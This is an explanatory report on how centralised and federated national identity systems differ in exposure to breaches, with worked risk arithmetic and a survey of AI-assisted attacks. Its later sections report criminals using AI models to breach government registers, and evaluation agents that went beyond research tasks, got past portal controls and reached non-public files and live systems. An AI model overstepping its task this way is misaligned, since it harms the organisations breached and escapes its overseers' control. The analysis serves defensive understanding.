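# Centralised and Federated National Identity Systems under Cheaper Automated Attack

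## The parts of a national identity system and what can be centralised

A national identity system is the set of records, numbers, documents and software that a state uses to tell its residents apart and let them prove who they are. People use it to file taxes, claim benefits, open bank accounts and, in Estonia, vote. Governments have designed these systems very differently. India holds the fingerprints, iris scans and basic details of its residents in one national database, Aadhaar. Denmark runs a single population register, the CPR. Estonia leaves data with the ministries that collected it and connects their databases through shared software called X-Road. The European Union is introducing a phone app that carries signed proofs of identity. A system's design largely determines what an intruder gains from one successful break-in, which matters more now that AI systems find exploitable software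 flaws quickly and cheaply.

A national identity system can be centralised in one respect and dispersed in another. Officials and journalists usually sort designs into "centralised" and "decentralised", which leaves out much of this detail.

### One bank account, six parts

When a woman opens a bank account in Tallinn, the state already has a record of her, because the hospital entered her birth in the population register, an official database about people. The register also produced her identifier, a number that singles out one person. According to the Estonian Ministry of the Interior, the first of its 11 digits shows sex, the next six give the date of birth, the next three distinguish children born on the same day, and the last is a check digit.

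Much of that number is easy to guess from a birthday, so the bank cannot treat knowing it as proof of identity. The bank needs authentication, which means proof that the customer is the person the identifier refers to. Estonians can authenticate themselves in several ways. PublicTechnology's *How Estonia made digital ID work through choice, transparency and trust* (2025) puts regular use of the identity card's chip at 64%, of a smartphone app at 53% and of a special SIM card at 19%.

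The chip carries a certificate, which is a type of credential. A credential is a digitally signed statement about a person that others can check. The body that signs it, called the issuer, uses a secret key, and others check the signature with the matching public key. Anyone who obtains the secret key can therefore forge statements that everyone will accept as genuine. A local company, SK ID Solutions, was long the issuer for Estonian identity cards. The Belgian firm Zetes took over new cards at the end of 2025, according to SK ID Solutions' *From Estonia to Europe*, while SK continues to support 2.8 million older certificates until November 2030.

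The bank is the relying party, an organisation that checks someone's identity or attributes. If it also wants facts that the card does not carry, such as a home address, it can request them from the population register. Swedbank, LHV, Citadele and Bigbank all do this, according to Nortal's *Estonia's population register answers around 1.30 million requests per day*.

### Centralised, federated and wallet designs

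Every national system has all six parts, but the designs arrange them differently. In a centralised design, one body keeps one database on everyone, and relying parties check people against it. An Indian bank that uses Aadhaar this way sends the customer's number and, for example, a fingerprint to the central database, which returns a yes or no, sometimes with a few personal details.

In a federated design, separate bodies keep their own registers and answer one another's queries under common rules. Estonia's federation is mainly of this kind, and its exchange layer, X-Road, is the shared software and rules that make the queries possible. Engineers often use "federation" more narrowly. In the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, it means federation of logins, in which one provider vouches for a user to several separately run relying parties.

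In a wallet design, the citizen controls an app that holds their credentials and presents them on request. The relying party checks the issuer's signature without contacting the issuer. Konstantinidis, Mavridis and Markakis (2026), in *The Decentralisation Paradox in Digital Identity*, treat this as the latest step in a long move from service-run to user-run identity. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* classes the wallet simply as another kind of federation, in which the user's own device confirms who the user is.

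### Four meanings of "centralised"

The most familiar meaning of centralisation concerns where the data is stored, and people most easily mistake this one for the whole question. Crowcroft and Nakib, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Digital Public Infrastructures*, point out that the location of data is independent of who can read or alter it. If citizens alone hold the keys to their encrypted records, it matters much less where the records are stored, although somebody could still block access to them. A government that keeps copies of the keys can still read the records even if they are spread over many machines.

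A system can also be central because it uses one identifier everywhere. An official or a thief can use a common number to match records from unrelated databases. *Introduction of X-tee* (Veldre, 2016), a guide for organisations joining Estonia's X-Road (X-tee in Estonian), describes a single request that uses a citizen's personal code to get a combined answer from three databases. A state can also combine data on a large scale while storing it separately. Statistics Estonia's *Use of state databases* lists cooperation with nearly 30 registers for the 2021 census.

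Logins can also be centralised. If every check passes through one service, an outage there stops all logins, and the operator builds up a record of who asked about whom. India's *Aadhaar Act 2016* (2016), published by the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, provides for such a record, containing the time of each check, the organisation that made it and the answer.

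The last meaning of "centralised" is the least visible because it need not involve personal data. It concerns who holds the signing keys and who decides which issuers and relying parties other participants should trust. The table compares the four systems under all four headings.

| System | Where data is stored | One identifier everywhere? | Who handles each login | Who holds signing keys and decides whom to trust |
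|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar (India) | One central database, including biometrics | One 12-digit number, with a substitute "virtual identity" | UIDAI for online checks; the relying party alone for offline checks | UIDAI signs credentials and approves organisations that run online checks |
| CPR (Denmark) | One central register of basic personal data | One CPR number | Not CPR, which is only a register; Danes log in through a separate service, MitID | The state decides who may query the register |
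| Estonia | Many registers with separate owners, one of them a population register covering all residents | One personal code, though health records carry internal identifiers | The relying party, by checking the citizen's card, app or SIM | SK ID Solutions and Zetes sign card certificates; a state agency admits members to X-Road |
| EU wallet | Credentials on citizens' phones; issuers keep their own registers | National numbers, none for the whole EU | The phone and the relying party, directly | State authorities and their appointed issuers sign; each member state keeps lists of trusted bodies |

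Every row combines centralised and decentralised parts. Aadhaar is the most centralised, yet Indians can now prove their identity without a query to the central database. UIDAI's *Aadhaar offline verification Handbook* (2026) describes signed QR codes, in use since 2018, and a new app from which the holder can share selected fields. UIDAI takes no part in the individual check, but it signs the data and registers the organisations that want to accept credentials from the app, so these checks still depend on trust in UIDAI.

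The EU wallet is closest to the other end, and its last column also leads back to the state. Denmark's row fits awkwardly because CPR has nothing to do with logins. CPR matters mainly for the first two columns and for the range of bodies that can use it. The CPR Office's *Executive Order on the Civil Registration System Act* allows public authorities and private parties with a legitimate interest to obtain its data.

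Central databases differ in how much they hold, and a decentralised system can record details that a central one leaves out. The Indian statute excludes race, religion, caste, language, income and medical history from Aadhaar's demographic data. Denmark's register includes church membership, according to *The Danish Civil Registration System (CPR)*, a page from NCRR, a Danish register-research centre. Estonia, the supposedly decentralised country of the three, records ethnicity and mother tongue as reported by residents.

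### Whether Estonia has a central database

Descriptions of Estonia contradict one another. Bee smart city's *Estonia smart nation on the Baltic Sea* says the country has "no central or master database". Biometric Update's *Estonia's platform seen as poster child for successful digital ID verification* reports that Colin Cook, the Scottish Government's director of digital, spoke of Estonia's single, central database when doubting that other countries could copy it.

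Estonia has tried to avoid centralised databases since 1996, according to Veldre, an analyst writing for the state's Information System Authority. That year, Veldre recounts, national television showed an illegal "superdatabase" that a hacker had put together. The journalists could use it to look up a person's home address by name and to see the Prime Minister's financial obligations.

Estonia nevertheless has a population register. The *Population Register Act* (2017), published in the official gazette, Riigi Teataja, makes it a state database under the control of the Ministry of the Interior. The Act lists 17 kinds of personal data, including name, personal code, residence, contact details, marital status, custody, education, and the person's parents, spouse and children. Public bodies must base their work on the register's basic data, which the law presumes correct. The register's software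 generates the personal codes that every other database uses.

Other organisations rely on it heavily. Nortal, a software company that analysed X-Road's public logs for December 2025 to May 2026, calls it Estonia's "central person database" and counts 171 organisations that query it, with about 1.3 million requests a day. That is roughly one in sixteen of the 21.27 million daily requests on the whole network reported in Nortal's *What is X-Road?*. Nortal used AI in the analysis and warns of possible errors, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

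The popular claim is therefore half right. Estonia keeps tax, health and business records in separate registers with different owners, and no single database contains them all. But one central database holds the name, number, address and family ties of every registered resident.

### The decentralisation paradox

Konstantinidis and colleagues argue more broadly that user-centred wallet designs move central control to new places instead of removing it. They call this the decentralisation paradox.

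The paper is conceptual and uses Critical Systems Thinking, which examines how a change in one part of a social and technical system causes unintended effects in another. Konstantinidis and colleagues first examined the EU wallet, American mobile driving licences, Japan's My Number Card, and schemes in Bhutan and Buenos Aires. They then sorted 21 earlier studies by whether each dealt with technical, legal, social or ethical questions, and found that only one covered all four. These four kinds of question are the corners of their "Digital Identity Tetrahedron", a framework for analysing identity systems.

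A relying party that receives a credential from a phone must know whether the signer had the right to issue it. It could judge each issuer for itself, but at national scale that leaves no common baseline of trust. It could instead consult a list of approved issuers, but then somebody has to decide who goes on the list. Credentials that need high assurance also require certification schemes, and keeping keys safe on a phone means depending on the companies that make its secure hardware and operating system.

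Bhutan is the most telling example because its designers chose technology meant to work without a central authority. The scheme has been anchored on three successive distributed ledgers, most recently Ethereum, but it still relies on official registries of trusted issuers. An act of parliament clarifies who may issue credentials and when those credentials stop being valid.

This argument is convincing as a correction to marketing, but it is hard to refute because almost any shared rule or list counts as centralisation. The paper offers no way to measure central control, and Konstantinidis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the framework empirically. The paper therefore cannot show whether a wallet system has less central control than Aadhaar or the same amount held by different parties.

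The risk also depends on which data is centralised. A list of trusted issuers contains no personal data about residents, so a thief who copies it learns nothing about them, but someone who tampers with it could get forged credentials accepted. Konstantinidis and colleagues call the wallet a single point of failure because one compromise could expose many credentials. That is true for the phone's owner, but breaking into one phone exposes far fewer people than copying a national register.

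### Disclosure, impersonation and loss of service

These cases involve three different harms. Disclosure means that someone obtains personal data they have no right to. Impersonation means that someone passes as another person. Loss of service means that people cannot prove who they are, or that a register stops working.

PublicTechnology reports that in July 2021 a hacker in Tallinn obtained the photos, names and personal codes of more than 286,000 people. The breach disclosed personal data but did not allow impersonation, because the stolen data was not enough to log in to public services or carry out transactions as somebody else. PublicTechnology attributes this to the decentralisation of data. A simpler explanation is that Estonia does not accept a code and a photo as authentication, and a country with one big database could follow the same rule.

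In the 2017 case, by contrast, researchers found a flaw in the encryption of around 750,000 identity documents, which raised the risk of impersonation without any register leaking. In 2007, waves of attacks cut people off from government websites, cash machines and online banking, whether or not anybody's data leaked.

Each kind of centralisation contributes mainly to one of these harms. Central storage makes a disclosure more damaging, and a common identifier makes stolen datasets easier to combine. A central login service exposes everyone to the same outage. Concentrated signing keys mainly increase the risk of impersonation, since a thief who obtains one can forge credentials in anybody's name. Control over trust can also cause loss of service. Konstantinidis and colleagues warn that a malicious actor with the power to revoke credentials could shut a person out of many services at once.

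Protecting a population register sometimes means losing the use of it, or even its data. Estonian law, as published in Riigi Teataja, allows the government to suspend use of the register if an emergency or a war threatens its security. The ministry must then protect the data or destroy them.

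## Blast radius and attack surface: how exposure is measured

The blast radius of a break-in is the number of people it exposes multiplied by the number of data fields it reveals about each. In Tallinn in 2021, a hacker took three fields (photo, name and personal code) on some 286,000 people, or about 858,000 data items. A copy of the whole population register would have given the hacker up to 17 kinds of data on every registered resident.

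Engineers use "blast radius" for accidents as well as attacks. In a book chapter on resilient systems, Google likens limiting the blast radius to dividing a ship into compartments so that one hole does not sink it. Slides from a USENIX conference on running large online services measure it by tenants (the customers who share a service), by resources, or by both. For a population register, the equivalent measures are the people and data fields affected.

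It helps to state the number of people affected and the number of facts taken about each, as well as the product of the two. A thief with ten million addresses and a thief with ten facts about each of a million people both hold ten million items, but they can do different things with them. Counts of "records" are even less precise. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government...* reports a security company's finding that hackers took 195 million taxpayer identities in a campaign that began in December 2025. Mexico has roughly 130 million inhabitants, so if the figure is right, it must include companies, dead people or duplicates.

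Blast radius is separate from the likelihood of a breach. A register on a well-guarded network may have an enormous blast radius and a small chance of a break-in. It is also separate from the harm that each lost item does. A home address matters little for most people and a great deal for someone hiding from a violent former partner. The expected harm in a year is roughly the product of all these things:

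likelihood of a break-in × people × fields × harm per item

Fixing software flaws makes a breach less likely. Holding less data, or capping how many records one account may look up, reduces the blast radius. Issuing identity numbers that the state can replace after a theft reduces the harm from each stolen number.

### Attack surface

The likelihood of a break-in depends partly on how many places an attacker can try. NIST's glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For a national register, these points include public web pages, staff logins, the connections that banks and ministries use, and the channels through which suppliers send software updates.

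Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting opportunities for attack instead of known bugs. They sort these opportunities by the targets and enablers of an attack, by channels and protocols, and by access rights. The method can show that one version of a system is more exposed than another, but it does not give the probability of a break-in next year, which also depends on who wants the data and how well each point of entry resists attack.

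Shrinking the attack surface can enlarge the blast radius. If ten ministries merge their registers into one database, attackers have nine fewer sets of servers, backups and administrator accounts to target, but a breach of any remaining server, backup or account may expose all ten registers. Splitting the database again reverses both effects.

The trade-off between blast radius and attack surface does not always hold. A central database that thousands of outside organisations can query has a large attack surface as well as a large blast radius, and deleting a field that nobody needs reduces the blast radius without adding a new way in. Separation also takes ongoing work. Google warns that very fine compartments give staff many more rules to keep consistent, while a single compartment around a whole server is easy to manage but protects much less.

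### A comparison of federated and self-sovereign logins

In *A comparative cyber risk analysis between federated and self-sovereign identity management systems* (Cambridge University Press, 2023), Le, Epiphaniou and Maple tried to compare attack surfaces across identity designs. They use "federated" to mean linked logins, not linked registers. "Self-sovereign" systems resemble wallets, with a shared registry of issuers' keys for checking credentials.

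One study collected 23 kinds of threat to federated systems and 20 to self-sovereign ones from earlier research, and sorted both lists into the same seven groups, such as attacks on login sessions and attacks on the issuer. It then applied the lists to logins across European borders. The federated example was the EU's eIDAS network, in which each member state runs a node. When an Estonian logs in to a Spanish service, the Spanish node passes the request to the Estonian one, Estonia authenticates the user, and the confirmation travels back. The study found no practical large-scale self-sovereign system, so it used a theoretical model built on a blockchain.

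Le and colleagues judged the two models on eight criteria, five for security (such as integrity and availability) and three for privacy (such as the user's control over disclosure). The self-sovereign model did better on all eight, though its advantage in confidentiality was slight and its advantage in availability depended on the right precautions. Attacks on it usually affect fewer people and spread more slowly, because the risk moves from servers to individual users' devices. This also makes repairs slower, because wallet users may not know they have a flaw that the operator of a central server could find and fix.

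The ratings deserve little weight because they are judgements, and they compare a working system with a design that gets credit for safeguards nobody had yet built at that scale. The article marks eIDAS down on confidentiality mainly because someone might eavesdrop on unencrypted traffic between nodes, yet it also describes the home country's node as encrypting its answer. The analysis covers only external attackers, not officials who misuse their access. The totals of 23 and 20 also do not measure size, since a single kind of threat to wallets has as many possible targets as there are phones.

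The finding about fewer victims is more reliable because it follows from where the data is stored. It holds only if the phones do not all fail together, and Konstantinidis and colleagues point out that wallets depend on an "oligopoly" of suppliers for some functions. The finding also does not cover the registers that issuers draw their data from, which remain in place when a country adopts wallets. The article's findings therefore cannot determine whether a country should keep one register or ten.

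### Splitting by person and splitting by subject

A government can divide a population's data by person, so that each register holds everything about some of the people, as when every province keeps its own files. It can also divide the data by subject, so that each register holds one kind of data, such as tax or health, about everyone.

National federations mostly split data by subject, such as tax. A thief who copies Estonia's tax register gets data on taxpayers from the whole country. One breach can still affect almost everybody, although it reveals only part of each person's life. The wallet splits data by person as far as possible, with one person's credentials on each phone.

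For its own services, Google recommends running programs that handle different classes of data, such as photos and text chats, under separate roles, and giving programs in different locations separate permissions and keys. If two programs share a role, an intruder who takes over one can reach whatever the other can. Similarly, two registers with separate names and owners form a single compartment if they share one administrator account.

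Google also describes "failure domains", complete and independent copies of a system, any of which can take over when another fails. They protect against loss of service, but each needs its own copy of the data. Copying a population register in this way, unlike splitting it, gives a thief more places from which to steal every record.

### One store or ten registers

Suppose a country of 10 million people records ten fields on each person, or 100 million data items in total. The government can keep them in one central store or split them by subject into ten single-field registers. Suppose also that each database has the same annual probability of a break-in, p, and that every break-in exposes the whole database.

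A central store that loses 100 million items with annual probability p has the same expected loss as ten small registers that each lose 10 million with the same probability. At p = 2%, both designs lose an average of 2 million items a year.

Splitting the central store into ten independent registers makes breaches more frequent but usually smaller. The central store is safe in 98% of years and loses everything in the other 2%. If each register has the same 2% annual risk, the chance that all ten survive the year is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, so at least one is breached in about 18% of years. The chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.02 to the tenth power, which is practically zero.

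Two additions make the example more realistic. The first is a shared flaw that exposes all ten registers at once, with annual probability q. The chance of total loss is then q + (1 − q) × p¹⁰, which is almost exactly q unless p is very high. The second is a higher p for small registers, which may have weaker defences. The table uses q = 0.5%, and p = 5% for the weaker registers.

| Design | Some breach in a year | Total loss in a year | Average items lost per year |
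|---|---|---|---|
| Central store, p = 2% | 2% | 2% | 2 million |
| Ten independent registers, p = 2% | 18% | practically zero | 2 million |
| Central store, p = 50% | 50% | 50% | 50 million |
| Ten independent registers, p = 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50 million |
| Ten registers, p = 2%, shared flaw 0.5% | 19% | 0.5% | 2.5 million |
| Ten registers, p = 5%, shared flaw 0.5% | 40% | 0.5% | 5.5 million |

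A small flaw shared by the ten registers raises the chance of total loss from practically zero to once in 200 years, which is still a quarter of the central store's risk. Nothing the registers do separately changes that chance nearly as much. The average loss in that row is higher partly because the example leaves the flaw out of the central store. If the store runs the same flawed component, its risk rises too, and the averages are equal again. Weaker defences more than double the average loss but leave the chance of total loss almost unchanged.

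Splitting by person would give the same figures for items lost, but the losses would fall on different people. At p = 2%, ten provincial registers with a million people each would expose every field for an average of 200,000 people a year. Ten single-field registers covering the same ten million people would expose an average of 1.8 million people a year, because any breach affects the whole population, but nearly always in only one field. Which is worse depends on the harm per item. Splitting by field may do little to protect people if a single field, such as church membership, is enough to harm them.

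### The premises of the case for federation

The claim that federation limits damage depends on three premises: break-ins at different registers are independent, each register is about as well defended as the central store would have been, and data stolen from different registers is hard to combine.

Breaches of separate registers can be linked because the registers share a component, much as the Estonian identity cards in the 2017 case shared one flaw, or because the same attacker targets them. According to Live Science, the Mexican campaign hit nine government agencies within two and a half months and took tax, vehicle, civil and property records, which a split by subject is supposed to keep apart. Claims Journal (2026) reports evidence of at least 20 specific vulnerabilities, so a single common flaw does not explain the spread. If breaches were independent, three or more of the ten registers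 in the example with p = 2% would be breached in the same year less than once in a thousand years.

The Mexican evidence is disputed. It comes from Gambit Security, a start-up that published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. SC Media reports that the tax authority and the electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, and the state of Jalisco also denied being breached. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI models the hackers used, told reporters they had banned the accounts involved. Their statements support the existence of a campaign but not the reported number of agencies or records.

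The assumption that registers are equally well defended is doubtful for a different reason. A small agency may lack the security staff of a national one, but its data has often not been worth the cost of stealing. If a break-in costs an attacker $100,000 in skilled labour, a register whose contents would sell for $20,000 is fairly safe. If the break-in costs $1,000, the same register is a reasonable target. A central store was always worth an expensive attack, so cheaper attacks raise p most for the registers that were previously not worth attacking.

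The difficulty of rejoining data depends above all on identifiers. Records that share a common number are trivial to match, but without one, even the state can fail to match them. The UK National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) explains that after someone has proved who they are, government must still find the right record in each system, which remains hard because old systems represent the same person in different ways. The report warns that a badly designed single identifier increases security and privacy risks, and mentions sector-specific identifiers, a different number for each area of government, as one way to manage those risks.

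Untidy records give people only limited protection, because a thief can use a dataset in which one match in ten is wrong, even though a benefits office cannot accept paying the wrong person. Names, birth dates and addresses are often enough to match records. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that postcode, birth date and gender alone single out 87% of Americans.

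Experiments by Lermen and colleagues show that language models can also match people from free text. In one, they took users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and tried to match the accounts again. With the threshold set so that 99% of proposed matches were right, their system found 45.1% of the true pairs, against 0.1% for an adaptation of older techniques. On a harder test with Reddit users, it found only 2.8%. People who link their own accounts are probably easier to identify than most, as the researchers acknowledge, and they did not try to match state registers. Ordinary software can already compare the structured fields in registers, so language models mainly add the ability to use free text, such as case notes and letters.

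Cheaper attack thus weakens all three premises, but it does not increase the amount of data in any one register. A break-in still exposes only one register, unless it gives the attacker access to another. The advantage of federation also shrinks over time, because nobody can take stolen data back. At p = 2%, the chance that all ten independent registers suffer at least one breach within five years is about one in 15 billion. At p = 50% it is 73%, against 97% for the central store.

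## What AI has changed about finding and exploiting flaws

How fast p rises, and for which registers, depends on what a break-in costs. To steal data through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw, turn it into a working attack, run the attack against as many targets as possible, and use the stolen data. AI has made all four steps cheaper, but by different amounts, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

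### Finding a flaw

By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025 (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026), and credits language models for the volume. Anthropic's Mythos model found 271 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser (The Mainstream, *CERT-In warns advanced AI systems are accelerating cyberattack risks*).

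Counts like these are a rough guide to how easy flaws have become to find. They rise when people report trivial flaws more diligently, and they leave out flaws that attackers keep to themselves. What attackers do is visible mainly to AI companies, which can see some of their customers' activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, whose AI-run search for flaws continued while they were away. One automated search produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. The group also confirmed several flaws in a major security product by testing them in its own lab.

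### Turning it into a working attack

VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, much the same as before the surge. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, the number exploited has doubled too, to about 1,400 out of 100,000, from fewer than 700 the year before. The share for 2026 may also rise, since attackers have had little time to work on flaws that became public in the autumn.

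Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap that changes everything for business* (2026) describes tests by Wiz, a cloud security company, and Irregular, a laboratory that tests AI models for security risks. AI agents completed sophisticated hacking challenges for under $50 in model costs, while human specialists would have cost close to $100,000, according to the article. This ratio of about 2,000 to one should not be applied to real ministries, because the challenges were designed to have solutions and both firms work in the security business. However, models have improved since the article was published in January 2026.

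An attacker with a valid login can skip the first two jobs. Anthropic found that most intrusions by one criminal collective began with compromised login details. The Danish bulk lookups, which involved an AI-written program, went through an authorised account. Anthropic also argues that public debate focuses too much on AI-built attacks, and that the greater risk is AI speeding up every stage of an operation.

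### Running it against many targets

The savings are easiest to see in real intrusions. According to TechCentral's *This is what an AI-run hacking spree looks like* (2026), AI agents broke into the websites of more than 100 companies for about $5,000 in model usage, or roughly $50 a company. In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that one attacker had breached more than 600 corporate firewalls in 55 countries in 39 days, about 15 a day. Frank on Fraud's *Hacker With No Skills Used AI To Break Into 600 Companies* describes the attacker as unable even to compile code. OODA Loop's *Amateur hacker used Claude and OpenAI agents to hack 14 companies* describes a similar but smaller case, which the research group OALABS investigated.

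Each target used to take a lot of work because every organisation's network is different, and somebody had to work out how it fitted together. AI agents now do much of that work. Anthropic observed that the people running attacks often did not understand the networks they were in and left the details to the model. One group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, adapting a single approach to each. Another breached a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

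Some thieves may pay even less than $50. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on AI access stolen from other customers, who were presumably billed for it.

Attacks have become faster as well as cheaper. India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, found that AI tools in one criminal campaign cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours (PTI, *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert*, 2026). An attacker who breaks in at night can therefore finish before an agency's staff arrive in the morning.

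### Making use of the data

The evidence is thinnest for the last job, though AI clearly helps with sorting. A Russian espionage group used Anthropic's Claude to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material. A French-speaking criminal combined several stolen datasets into a searchable service, including one with the bank details of about 400,000 telecoms customers. Another French-speaking hacker built a search engine for exposing individuals from about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic reported all three cases. They fit with Lermen and colleagues' experiments on matching accounts, which also indicate that joining stolen data is getting easier.

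To make money from stolen data, a thief still needs someone to pay for it. One group asked for between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of stolen data, but the asking price doesn't show that anyone paid. A thief who wants to impersonate people also needs relying parties to accept stolen personal details as proof of identity, which Estonia's public services do not. Identity checks protect less where software can get past them, and the same group mass-produced verified accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces.

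### Why discovery can outrun repair

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found through Glasswing, its project for securing widely used software. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Some fixes may be missing from the ledger, and maintainers have had little time to act on recent reports, but the gap is too large for missing records alone to explain.

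Anyone willing to pay for more computing can expand a search for flaws, but repairs depend on people. A maintainer has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. Then every organisation that runs the software has to install the new version. For a benefits agency, that may mean testing it against decades-old programs and interrupting a service.

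Faster repair reduces a maintainer's backlog only if fixes outnumber new reports. Suppose a maintainer receives 100 valid reports a month and can fix 40. The backlog grows by 60 a month, or 720 a year. If AI doubles repairs to 80 a month but triples reports to 300, the backlog grows by 220 a month.

Microsoft's October total shows that a rich company can repair flaws in bulk, but its customers still have to apply the repairs. Microsoft bundles the 1,400 fixes so that a ministry doesn't have to install them one by one, but the ministry must still test the bundle and find a time to install it. Once a fix is public, delay carries a new risk, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Repairing only some weaknesses is also risky. CERT-In found that victims who did this were attacked again within days, on a larger scale.

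### Deliberate break-ins

News reports use "AI hacks" to describe both people using AI to break into systems and AI agents going beyond their task while a company was testing them. The two need different remedies because a developer can restrain its own test agents but not a criminal using someone else's model.

The largest confirmed theft of state identity records among the recent cases was deliberate. Anthropic found that the Russian espionage group, whose activity matches public reporting on the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, had broken into a North African government technology authority. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. It got in with stolen login details and then took over the server that controlled the authority's accounts, which gave it access to both sets of records.

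It is unclear how much of this intrusion AI carried out. Anthropic reports that the group used AI at every stage of its operations, and that people generally chose the targets and reviewed the results across the cases it investigated. It does not specify which work AI did in the North African theft. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) connects Claude to the reconnaissance and preparation for this break-in. Both accounts rest on Anthropic's investigation, so they do not confirm each other. Anthropic has unusually good evidence of how its customers used Claude, but less evidence of what happened inside the victim's network.

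The undergraduates' group also stole citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic does not say how many people's details the group took.

On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach apparently carried out by an AI agent. The breach affected an unnamed organisation, not a national register. The AEPD's president, Francisco Pérez Bes, says in *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* that the agent logged in successfully and then searched the application for weaknesses on its own. It could change personal data and read invoices. This account comes from the affected organisation, and the regulator had not yet analysed it.

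The agent seems to have chosen its own steps, but somebody probably chose the victim. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, infers that the agent was used deliberately, which is the natural reading of the regulator's description of it as an instrument.

The changed data deserves as much attention as the invoices. Disclosing a record leaves the original intact, but altering it can deprive someone of a benefit or assign their address to a stranger. Estonian law presumes that the basic data in the population register is correct, so a similar change there could spread to every public body that relies on it.

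The disputed Mexican campaign also counts as deliberate crime, but it is weaker evidence of what attackers can take from a national register using AI. Neither the size of the theft nor AI's part in it will be settled until an independent investigator examines the agencies' systems.

### Agents that overstepped during tests

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up statistics about Australia as part of an internal evaluation. A government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, repeatedly refused its requests. The agent got around the refusals and accessed non-public files, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). It also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September.

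The portal holds totals, such as health spending, and is separate from the systems that handle claims and personal records. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent reached patient records, and the Australian government believed no personal information was involved. CNN's *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* (2026) opens by calling the target a "national healthcare database", which makes the incident sound worse than it was. The non-public files were not particularly sensitive, and the government has since published them.

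The break-in is still alarming because it took so little to trigger. OpenAI's staff had given the agent a research task, and nobody told it to get past the portal's controls. OpenAI noticed in August. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in, it wrote to a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. A criminal with the same access would have had that time to look around.

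CERT-In describes similar events in India. AI companies told Indian organisations that agents in research and evaluation had gone beyond their assigned tasks and reached live systems. The agents read business records containing personal data, using login details that the organisations had left exposed. None of the organisations knew of the access until the AI company disclosed it, PTI reports.

Similar incidents have affected other governments. *More rogue AI attacks reported* (Gibson, 2026) says OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the US Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) describes an attempt, which should not count as a breach. Three cases that the research lab Transluce described in September, including one at the Australian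 Institute of Health and Welfare, should not count as breaches either. The agents there got past controls meant to keep bots out but exposed no private data.

These agents caused the kind of intrusion a criminal would, but without a criminal motive. Their developers looked for the incidents and reported them. Attackers who use freely available tools don't report theirs, so the public record looks more complete than it is. *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a group that stole government documents using an open-source agent, which it ran mainly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The security firm CloudSEK learned of the operation because the group had left one of its own servers exposed.

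### The "first known" claims

A case of AI hacking a government network was public by late July, two months before Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare incident the first known one, so his claim is wrong if taken broadly. PCrisk's *AI Agents Are Now Running Cyberattacks Unsupervised* describes that case, an intrusion at a Thai ministry in which criminals let an AI agent work with little or no supervision. The threat intelligence firm Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko uncovered it.

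Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier Chinese state-sponsored operation, which the company detected in mid-September 2025. Qasim (2025), in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, lists government agencies among the targets and reports that the attackers breached a small number of organisations. The operation is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because a targeted agency was not necessarily breached.

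Albanese's claim may hold if it is narrowed to say that Australia is the first publicly known case in which an AI agent broke into a government system without anyone intending a break-in. Even that is provisional, because governments may not have learned of these incidents in the order they happened. Spain's "first" is narrower still, because it refers only to the first notification that one regulator, the AEPD, received. The AEPD warns that a single case does not establish a trend.

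Disagreement about how far attacks are automated comes partly from the same loose wording. Justin Hornsby, chief information officer of Alpha Group, told the Institute for Security Studies in October that "we are not seeing fully automated attacks quite yet". PCrisk had already described a ransomware operation that an agent carried out from start to finish. Both can be right if "fully automated" includes choosing the victim. The distinction matters little to someone defending a register, because a person can pick a hundred victims in an afternoon.

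### Which systems lose their protection

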